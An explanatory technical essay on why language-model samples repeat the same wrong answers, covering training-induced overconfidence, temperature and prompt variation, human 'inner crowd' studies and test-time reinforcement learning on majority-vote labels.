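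A change of prompt is a reason to repeat the check. Zhang and colleagues took batches of GPT-4.1 mini samples from Ding's study and compared pairs drawn for the same GPQA question under different conditions, often with different prompts. The most common answer differed between the two batches in 40% of the pairs, and in 17% of the pairs where at least 98% of the samples in one of the batches agreed.

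Someone should also read the answers that were unanimous but marked wrong. Some may be correct, with the mistake in the answer key, which makes agreement look less reliable than it is. Others may cluster in one topic or type of question. The system can then send such questions to a person even when every sample agrees.

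## Why a model repeats the same mistake

The cause of a wrong answer partly determines whether it repeats across samples. Samples tend to give different answers when nothing in the model's training favours one, but most will give the same wrong answer when the training text, the wording of the question or the layout of the options favours it. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause.

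| Cause | Example | Across samples |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary fact that the training text rarely states | An obscure person's birthday | Varies |
| A task that the model handles badly | Counting the letters in a word | Varies within a narrow range |
| A falsehood common in the training text | A popular misconception | Repeats |
| A fact that has changed since training | The name of a mayor who has left office | Repeats |
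| A frequent phrase that almost fits | "Out of his mind", said of a woman | Repeats |
| A preference for certain option positions | Avoiding option D | Repeats while the order is fixed |
| A misreading of the question | Reading "may influence" as "influences" | Repeats |

The evidence for these patterns is uneven. The row on outdated facts, for instance, is an inference. If all the training text names the former mayor, nothing in that text would lead a model to name anyone else.

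### Guesses at arbitrary facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. Einstein's appears in the training text many times, but an obscure person's may appear only in a single obituary, or not at all.

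Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting errors with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday the text never gave, and a model can only guess at those. The researchers prove that, with high probability,

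error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

The singleton rate is the 20% in this example, w is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training statements. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million statements, this minimum falls to about 8%. A miscalibrated model can have a lower error rate, for example by always replying "I don't know".

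The theorem concerns how often a model is wrong, while calibration is the reason to expect its guesses to vary. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so two samples will rarely match. The three dates for Kalai fit this, but they are only one example.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models guess. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so any guess has a better expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made almost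 three times as many errors.

The same scoring also rewards a model for making the same guess every time. Suppose a model's information supports three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If it samples them in those proportions, it is right 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 40% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours the second policy, under which the samples no longer reveal any doubt. (For a birthday with 365 equally likely dates, both policies score the same.)

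Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the model loses nine points for an error, so answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% sure. This would discourage guessing, but it wouldn't stop a model from giving a wrong answer to which it assigns 99% probability.

### Errors with a fixed source

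TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that models copy errors from their training text. Ganesh and colleagues found that most TruthfulQA errors were stable in their tests, which fits this explanation, though they did not trace any error to particular training text. Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

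A model can also repeat a mistake when it misses a detail of the question and produces a frequent phrase that doesn't fit. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model assigns the same probabilities to completions of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". It is therefore wrong at least half the time on average across the two sentences. If "his mind" is the more frequent phrase and has a probability of 70%, the model completes the sentence about the woman incorrectly in 70% of samples. Modern models use the whole sentence, but they can make the same kind of mistake when they treat two different questions alike.

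Letter counting is a less extreme case. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, and infer that the error came from how DeepSeek-V3 handled the task.

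The best evidence for position preferences is the avoidance of option D in Ding's shuffling test, since shuffling changes only where each answer's text appears. Shuffling also lowered accuracy on GPQA. But position cannot explain every repeated error. On some GPQA questions, every participant who tried the question got the same wrong answer in all of their samples, across different prompts. On AIME, which has no answer options, confident errors often differed between batches.

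Misreadings are harder to identify, because the answer alone rarely shows how a model understood the question. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested everyday reasoning with pairs of prompts that could differ by a single word. Different models failed on the same items, including one about soup getting colder, and people failed on some of them too. Random slips are unlikely to explain this agreement between models, but it doesn't measure how often one model repeats its answer.

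*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) asked each question in several paraphrases and found that models kept choosing the same wrong answer on 60 to 75% of the questions, depending on the model. The paper attributes this to ambiguous wording, because many of these questions contained hedges such as "may influence" or had several clauses. But a misconception or a consistent misreading of clear wording would produce the same result. When the pattern appears in most of a benchmark, the models may also be reading the task in a way that doesn't match the answer key.

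### How later training narrows the answers

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to be useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is better. In reinforcement learning, it writes replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

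Training a model to predict text tends to make its answers calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a model whose most common answer has a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training should already have lowered it if the correction was easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Training that rewards right answers or preferred replies doesn't supply this correction.

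Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, shows how the narrowing can continue without limit. It minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

Here σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and the margin is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, whether or not the model has learned anything about the subject. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain confident errors. The formula implies only that training keeps widening the margin between the replies in its own pairs. Experiments are needed to show whether the effect carries over to wrong answers on new questions.

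Even random rewards might make a model's answers less varied. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that the answers a model already favours receive more of these rewards because they appear more often. This needs further argument, since in the simplest form of reinforcement learning a reward unrelated to the reply has no effect on average.

### Measurements before and after

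The early evidence came from OpenAI, which in 2023 published GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts as an example of a well-calibrated base model whose later version was less well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and style of reply. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. Base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, whatever their size, but many models with further training were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

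In some of their results, however, base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, although it often led by only a modest share of the samples. Models with later training were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on harder mathematics problems. Later training therefore doesn't make agreement overstate accuracy on every task.

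Huang and colleagues tested one Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 22,267 trivia questions across its published stages of training. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
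|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.94 |

The number of confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, but confident correct answers also became far more common. The figure in the fourth column, which roughly tripled, is therefore a fairer measure of the harm.

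These errors also tended to repeat. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from two models that had been trained further after their initial training, and drew ten new samples for each question at temperature 0.7. About 68% of Mistral-7B's samples repeated the wrong answer and about 7% gave the right one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were about 72% and 6%. Confident errors were most common on questions about fairly obscure subjects, where a base model, which has only the initial training, would be expected to vary its guesses. A gap in knowledge can thus produce varied errors in a base model and repeated errors after further training.

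The paper's figures may be unreliable because its tables are inconsistent. One shows Qwen3-8B's confident errors rising 35-fold after further training, and another shows a tenfold rise. The paper's claim that changes in the models' weights explain most of the increase is also doubtful. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model. After further training it made 1,630, but this fell to 864 when the researchers removed the chat formatting from the prompt. For Llama 3 8B the counts were 18, 637 and 108, so the formatting accounted for most of that model's rise.

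Studies of reinforcement learning on its own also find narrowing. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first token fell steadily during training and that sampled replies became more alike in meaning and style. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines Llama 3.1 8B trained with GRPO, a widely used method that scores each reply against others to the same question. The model became more confident in its replies, and the gap in average probability between right and wrong replies shrank. The smaller gap is more worrying for error detection than a general rise in confidence, because flagging wrong replies depends on that gap.

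### Which causes have experiments behind them

In 2025, Tan and colleagues suggested that self-consistent errors might come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by supervised training, and they called for controlled experiments to find out. Some later experiments have changed the training objective while keeping the model the same.

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the same data, once with the ordinary loss and once with a cap on the margin. The model began with 1,615 confident errors. After eight passes, it had 2,409 confident errors and 43.8% accuracy with the ordinary loss, compared with 1,559 and 47.6% with the cap. This is good evidence that unlimited margin growth can create confident errors in this model. It doesn't explain the 1,615 errors the model started with, and the cap barely reduced that number. The effect isn't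 universal, since Qwen3-8B's margins didn't grow uncontrollably under ordinary DPO and the cap made little difference.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-3B. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.210 after unconstrained GRPO, 0.125 when a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and 0.132 with the paper's own method, which aims to keep more of the reasoning gain. The loss of calibration thus depends on the training setup. These figures don't measure how often a wrong answer repeats across samples, so the link to self-consistent errors is an inference.

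Most of the studies above compare the errors of models that are already trained, which leaves several explanations open. To test whether a model's repeated mistakes come from its training text, researchers could train two models on texts that differ only in how often a false claim appears, then sample both and count how often each repeats the claim.

Liew and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves around an answer, which indicates how easily a small change to the weights would disturb that answer. The curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for repeated errors as for facts, which fits their hypothesis that repeated errors depend on brittle memorisation. But a popular misconception appears in many contexts, just as a fact does, so by their reasoning its curvature should be similar to a fact's. If their hypothesis is right, many of the repeated errors they measured did not come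 from popular misconceptions, and their detector may miss the errors that do.

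## What temperature and varied prompts can change

When a mistake is the model's most common answer, taking more samples under the same settings only repeats it. A user can easily change the temperature or the prompt, and either change alters the distribution of answers being sampled.

### How temperature reshapes a distribution

Temperature changes the probability of every possible next token before the software draws one. If token i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T

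new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give an equivalent formula, which divides the model's raw score for each token by T before converting the scores into probabilities. Here is the effect on three tokens:

| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
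| Second | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Temperature never changes how the tokens are ranked by probability, because raising two probabilities to the same positive power leaves the larger one larger. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

The ranking of the answers can change, because several reasoning paths can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model's first token commits it to one of four paths. One path has probability 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, and the other three have probability 0.2 each and lead to the right one.

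| Temperature | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 53% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% |

The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one at a temperature of about 0.63. Above that, a large enough vote returns the right answer, and below it the wrong one. But if the 0.4 path were right and the other three shared a mistake, raising the temperature past 0.63 would change the result of the vote from right to wrong. A high temperature favours answers that many paths reach, so it helps only if those answers are right.

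Raising the temperature also makes each sample less reliable. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and at each step the model, at temperature 1, gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong token 0.01. The chance of getting all 50 steps right is 93% at temperature 0.7, 61% at 1, and 34% at 1.2.

Unlikely answers turn up more often at high temperatures, so coverage can improve. If the third token in the first table were the only one that led to the right answer, ten samples would include it 20% of the time at temperature 0.5, 65% at 1 and 88% at 2.

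Temperature cannot add knowledge the model lacks, because the formula uses only the probabilities the model already has. If a single token decides whether the model dates the bridge to 1913 or 1931, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, 1913 remains more likely at every temperature. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 0.6. The samples then agree less, but they provide no new information about the bridge or about the model's grounds for its answer.

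Changing the temperature cannot distinguish an informed model from an uninformed one with the same predictive distribution, because it affects both in the same way.

### What happens at different temperatures

Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature on mathematics problems made single samples less accurate but made votes more accurate, provided there were enough samples for the vote to settle. These votes were often most accurate near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, because it takes more samples to identify the most likely answer when the distribution is flatter.

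They also tried adjusting the temperature during a vote. Their rule lowers it by 0.1 when the gap between the top two answers is narrow and raises it by 0.1 when the gap is wide. With 40 samples per MATH problem, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 36.5% to 38.7%, averaged over ten starting temperatures. At the best starting temperature, accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the rule mostly helps when the starting temperature is poorly chosen. Lowering the temperature in a close vote can also put a wrong answer ahead. In the four-path example, the right answer leads narrowly at 0.7 but trails at 0.6.

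Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that changing the temperature seldom changed the result of a vote. The leading answer differed between temperatures of 0.7 and 1 in 2.9% of 1,575 question-model pairs. The rate was 0.4% for Gemma 3 4B and 6.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that further sampling produces only surface variation.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions were yes-or-no and the prompt asked for just the answer. When a single token determines the answer, temperature cannot change which answer is more probable, so the most common answer can change only by chance in a finite batch of samples. Temperature can have more effect in a model that reasons before answering, as the GPT-OSS models do. The test also provides little evidence about long mathematical solutions, where many different paths can lead to one answer.

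Wu and colleagues tested whether combining samples from several temperatures improves coverage. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy reply, from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Across five sets of mathematics, programming and social-reasoning questions, combining the temperatures raised coverage by an average of 7.3 percentage points over temperature 0.6 alone. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, coverage rose from 18 of 30 problems (60.0%) to 22 (73.3%).

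The combined runs used about twelve times as many samples, so some of the gain could come from quantity. To test this, the researchers drew 13,312 samples per problem from that model on the 2025 AIME, all at one temperature. Right final answers appeared on a few more problems, but an AI judge that read the reasoning rejected them as lucky guesses. Combining several temperatures still solved about two more of the 30 problems than the single-temperature run did. This is reasonable evidence that varying the temperature solves problems that more samples alone don't, but it comes from one model and two problems.

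Wu and colleagues' claim that some problems are solvable only at certain temperatures is harder to establish. In their main illustration, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If its success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail every sample at 0.9 about 14% of the time.

These gains would also do little to improve the result of a vote. An answer that appears twice in 1,024 samples will almost certainly lose, and the models' average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature.

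Agreement across temperatures can also be misleading. To save computation, Wu and colleagues stopped sampling answers to a question once at least 80% of the samples agreed at each temperature and all the temperatures had the same leading answer. Coverage on the AIME and MATH problems didn't change. But on Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's coverage fell from 55% to 42%. Their method also left out the lowest temperatures, which might explain part of the drop. The rest would come from questions where the samples agreed on a wrong answer at every temperature, so sampling stopped before a right one appeared.

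### The case for varying the prompt

Changing the prompt can do more than changing the temperature, because the model responds to different text and may rank individual tokens differently. A user can rephrase the question, ask for a different reasoning strategy, or assign a persona such as a sceptical examiner. If a batch has equal numbers of samples from several prompts, each answer's share of the vote approaches its average probability across those prompts as the batch grows.

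The argument for mixing prompts is strongest when each prompt misleads the model on different questions. With three yes-or-no questions and three prompts, for example, each prompt might mislead the model on a different question, so that the model is right 20% of the time on that question and 80% on the other two. With any single prompt, a majority vote over many samples gets two of the three questions right. Splitting the samples evenly among the prompts makes the model's average chance of being right 60% on every question, so a large vote gets all three right.

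Mixing the three prompts raises expected accuracy from 66% to 78%, even with only nine samples per question, three from each prompt. This doesn't require knowing which prompt misleads the model on which question. But if all three mislead it on the same question, its average chance of answering that question correctly stays at 20%, and mixing them doesn't help.

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is a simple case where varying the prompt should remove a bias. If each answer appears equally often in each position, a preference for certain positions no longer favours any answer, though the model may still prefer a wrong one for its content.

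Several temperatures at once also make a mixture, but a less varied one, since all of its distributions come from the same token probabilities.

### Asking one person twice

Research on people gives some idea of how much a second guess from the same source helps. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. One group gave it immediately and another three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess.

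*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) gives the errors from Vul and Pashler's original data. Averaging a person's two guesses gave a mean squared error about 8% lower than that of the first guess alone when the second guess came immediately, and 18% lower when it came after three weeks. Vul and Pashler estimated that the two immediate guesses were worth as much as guesses from 1.11 different people, and the two delayed guesses as much as guesses from 1.32. The second guess was therefore worth about a tenth of another person's guess when it was immediate, and about a third when it was delayed.

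When Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also found that averaging the guesses improved on the first guess, both immediately and after three weeks. Zwaan (2014) notes that the improvement was not significantly larger after the delay.

Getting people to think differently can also help. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* describes an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, published in 2009, in which people had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate from that perspective. Averaging the two estimates achieved about half the gain of averaging the first estimate with another person's. Asking for a second estimate without these instructions did little.

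The wording of such instructions matters. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* reports experiments in which people who had to consider whether their first guess was too high or too low made worse second guesses, which tended to be more extreme.

Averaging repeated samples from one model doesn't remove the model's bias, and the same is true of many guesses from one person. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found that the average of many estimates from the same person was hardly ever better than the average of two estimates from different people.

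Waiting may help people because they forget their first guess or because different facts come to mind. It adds nothing for a language model, because a new conversation has no record of the first answer and the model's weights are the same three weeks later. Changing the prompt is closer to what Herzog and Hertwig did.

The human studies also averaged numbers. An average can be close to the truth when one guess is too high and the other too low, whereas voting can only select an answer that appears among the samples.

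### Assigned strategies in a mathematics competition

Nitarach tested varied prompts in a 2026 competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. The system gave GPT-OSS-120B eight attempts per problem at temperature 1 and chose an answer by weighted vote. The original prompt asked for step-by-step work with planning and checking. Three alternatives told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to identify the type of problem before solving it.

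| Eight attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All with the original prompt, average of 21 runs | 39.3 |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one type first | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All small cases first | 37 |
| All working backwards | 39 |
| All identifying the type first | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more variety makes the score worse and gives two reasons. The first is that sampling at temperature 1 already makes the errors differ, so varying the prompts doesn't help. His evidence is a negative error correlation, but as shown earlier, his formula produces one for any batch with both right and wrong answers. A more relevant test used temperature 0.5, where varied prompts should be able to help more. Two attempts with each prompt solved 36 problems, compared with 38 for the original prompt alone.

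The second reason is that the alternative prompts were weaker, so including them lowered the average chance of a right answer. This fits the scores better. The four prompts solved an average of 37.8 problems when used alone, and an equal mixture of them solved 38. If the prompts had failed on different problems, the mixture should have done clearly better than their average.

But these differences are small compared with the noise. Scores with the original prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7 across the 21 runs, and Nitarach ran each mixture only once. A mixture that scored 40 could have a true average from about 37 to 43. With another prompt, which told the model to write code first, the model solved 41 problems on the first run, then 38 and 34. The experiment gives no reason to expect a large gain from assigned strategies, but it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three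 problems.

It also tested only prompts that one person designed for one type of problem. A set of equally good prompts that fail on different problems would be a fairer test of the idea.

### More varied words, but not always more ideas

Open-ended requests make it easier to see how much variety a setting produces, because they have no right answer for the samples to agree on. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests and drew 50 replies to each at temperature 1. They measured the similarity between the replies' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8.

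They describe these settings as maximally aggressive, but they also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which removes the least likely tokens. In a second test they raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Fewer pairs of replies had very high similarity scores, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ. One reply may compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short metaphors about time. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 20 to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three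 times as often, so the replies do repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison with replies to unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether prompts could increase variety. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives. In one alternative, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something different.

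All five alternatives spread the replies over more directions in the embedding space. With the poet persona, the effective number of directions within one model's replies rose from 17 to 29. But when a language model labelled the main idea of each reply, the effective number of ideas across all the models rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that had a clear label. The share of replies without a clear label roughly doubled, which makes both results less certain.

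When samples are used for voting or error detection, varied wording can hide repeated content. Someone who tries a new persona should therefore count the different answers it produces rather than rely on how different the replies look. Additional answers help only if some of them are right.

### What rewording can reveal

Rewording the prompt also tests whether the answer depends on the wording. Samples from a single prompt can all agree even if a small change in wording would produce a different answer.

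Ganesh and colleagues measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. They took the option whose text had the highest probability under the model rather than sampling replies, so repeating a prompt would have given the same choice every time. Any disagreement therefore came from their changes to the prompt.

When only the order of the options in Med-HALT's medical questions was changed, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat was about 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across the different orders. Yet the model changed its choice at least once on about 60% of the questions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so comparing only overall accuracy would have made the model look stable.

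Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its choice on only 31% of the questions. On one question about a pregnant woman and a test for Lyme disease, it chose the antibiotic tetracycline, which carries risks in pregnancy, whatever the order of the options. The version of the model without instruction training made the same error with the original order but switched to other options when the order changed. Varying the prompt this way would therefore have signaled a possible error only in the version without instruction training.

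The share of questions with any change is a strict measure because one different choice is enough, and it can only grow as more versions are added. A user deciding how much to trust an answer would learn more from comparing how much answers vary between wordings with how much they vary within one. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time for half of all reasonable wordings and 10% of the time for the other half, for an average of 50%. Twenty samples from one wording would typically miss this average by about 41 percentage points, while one sample from each of 20 wordings would miss it by about 11.

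With one sample per wording, though, the user cannot tell whether the disagreement comes from the wordings or from ordinary sampling. With two samples from each of ten wordings, the user can compare agreement within a wording to agreement across wordings, and the typical error rises only to 14 points. In this example, two samples from the same wording would usually match, but samples from different wordings would match only about half the time.

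The new wordings must also keep the meaning of the question. Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased the Wiki-FACTOR questions with a program and didn't check that the meaning stayed the same. If a paraphrase asks something slightly different, a different answer may be correct rather than a sign that the model is sensitive to wording.

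## Training a model on its own majority answer

If agreement among samples is good evidence of truth, a developer should be able to train a model on its own majority answers instead of on answers that people have checked. But if agreement shows only which answer the model gives most often, this training should make the model more consistent without making its majority answers more accurate. Experiments since 2025 support parts of both predictions.

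### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answer key. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample 64 replies to a question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the replies, and give a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest.
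4. Adjust the model's weights so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

If 20 of the 32 replies match the label, the average reward is 0.625. Each matching reply is 0.375 above average, and each of the others is 0.625 below. If all 32 match, every reward equals the average, so the question has no effect on the weights. Each new round samples from the updated model, so the labels can change during training.

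The table shows the accuracy of a single sample, in percent, before and after training on each benchmark. AMC is a set of competition problems that are easier than those in AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
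| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

The gains were much larger in mathematics than on GPQA's four-option science questions, as the gains from voting itself usually are. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, so it did more than memorise its own majority answers.

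The Qwen results are weaker evidence for majority labels than they look. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen models improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The Llama and Mistral models gained less, but they still improved on most of the benchmarks.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, but before training it solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterwards. It was probably failing many easy problems because it reached the limit or didn't state its answer properly. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues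 (2026) applied the method to a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions, and its score rose from 73.2% to 77.9%.

### How single samples catch up with the vote

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where the reward pushes the model. Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If training continued with the same label until it could improve the total no further, the result would be

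new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

In practice, an update moves the model only part of the way toward its majority answer. The formula doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so training reinforces wrong majority answers as well as right ones.

Suppose a model answers two questions, and each round of training doubles the odds of its most probable answer to each. On question A, the right answer has probability 0.60. On question B, the earlier example, a wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the right one 0.30.

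| Rounds | A: right answer | B: right answer | B: favourite wrong answer | Average accuracy of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 21% | 62% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 87% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 96% | 50.0% |

A large vote gets A right and B wrong throughout, so its accuracy stays at 50%, while the accuracy of a single sample rises to the same level. More generally, He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. Single-sample accuracy then approaches the modal-hit rate of the original model.

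The training lowers coverage, which for ten samples of B falls from 97% to 18% after five rounds. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that most remedies treat wrong majority labels as a fixed problem and overlook how the problem worsens during training.

He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. Its greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

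### Can training beat the original vote?

In the example, training cannot raise accuracy above 50%. But Zuo and colleagues report that after training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than that of its 16-sample vote before training. They give two main explanations.

One explanation is that the labels improve along with the model. This can sustain progress once it has begun, but something else must first change the majority answer on questions where that answer is wrong.

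The other explanation is what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. Its wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the label even when the label was wrong, and they correctly received 0. I don't think this explains much. Suppose 5 of 32 replies match a wrong label and the other 27 are wrong in other ways. About 84% of the rewards are correct, but all the replies that score above 0 are wrong. The update therefore favours a wrong answer, whereas using the true answer as the label would have given every reply 0 and left the model unchanged.

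Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. A model uses the same weights for every question, and each update adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions. If B suggested changes have typical size s and average alignment ρ (0 if their directions are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then

size of the total change = s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 between the changes that correct labels suggest on questions where the majority was right, and 0.007 where it was wrong. Over 256 questions, changes with an alignment of 0.022 add up to about 41 times the size of one, compared with 16 times for unrelated changes. The errors introduced by majority labels had an alignment below 0.001, so they largely cancelled out. The researchers estimate that even on 76 questions with a wrong majority, the first update raised the chance of a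 right answer 82% of the time.

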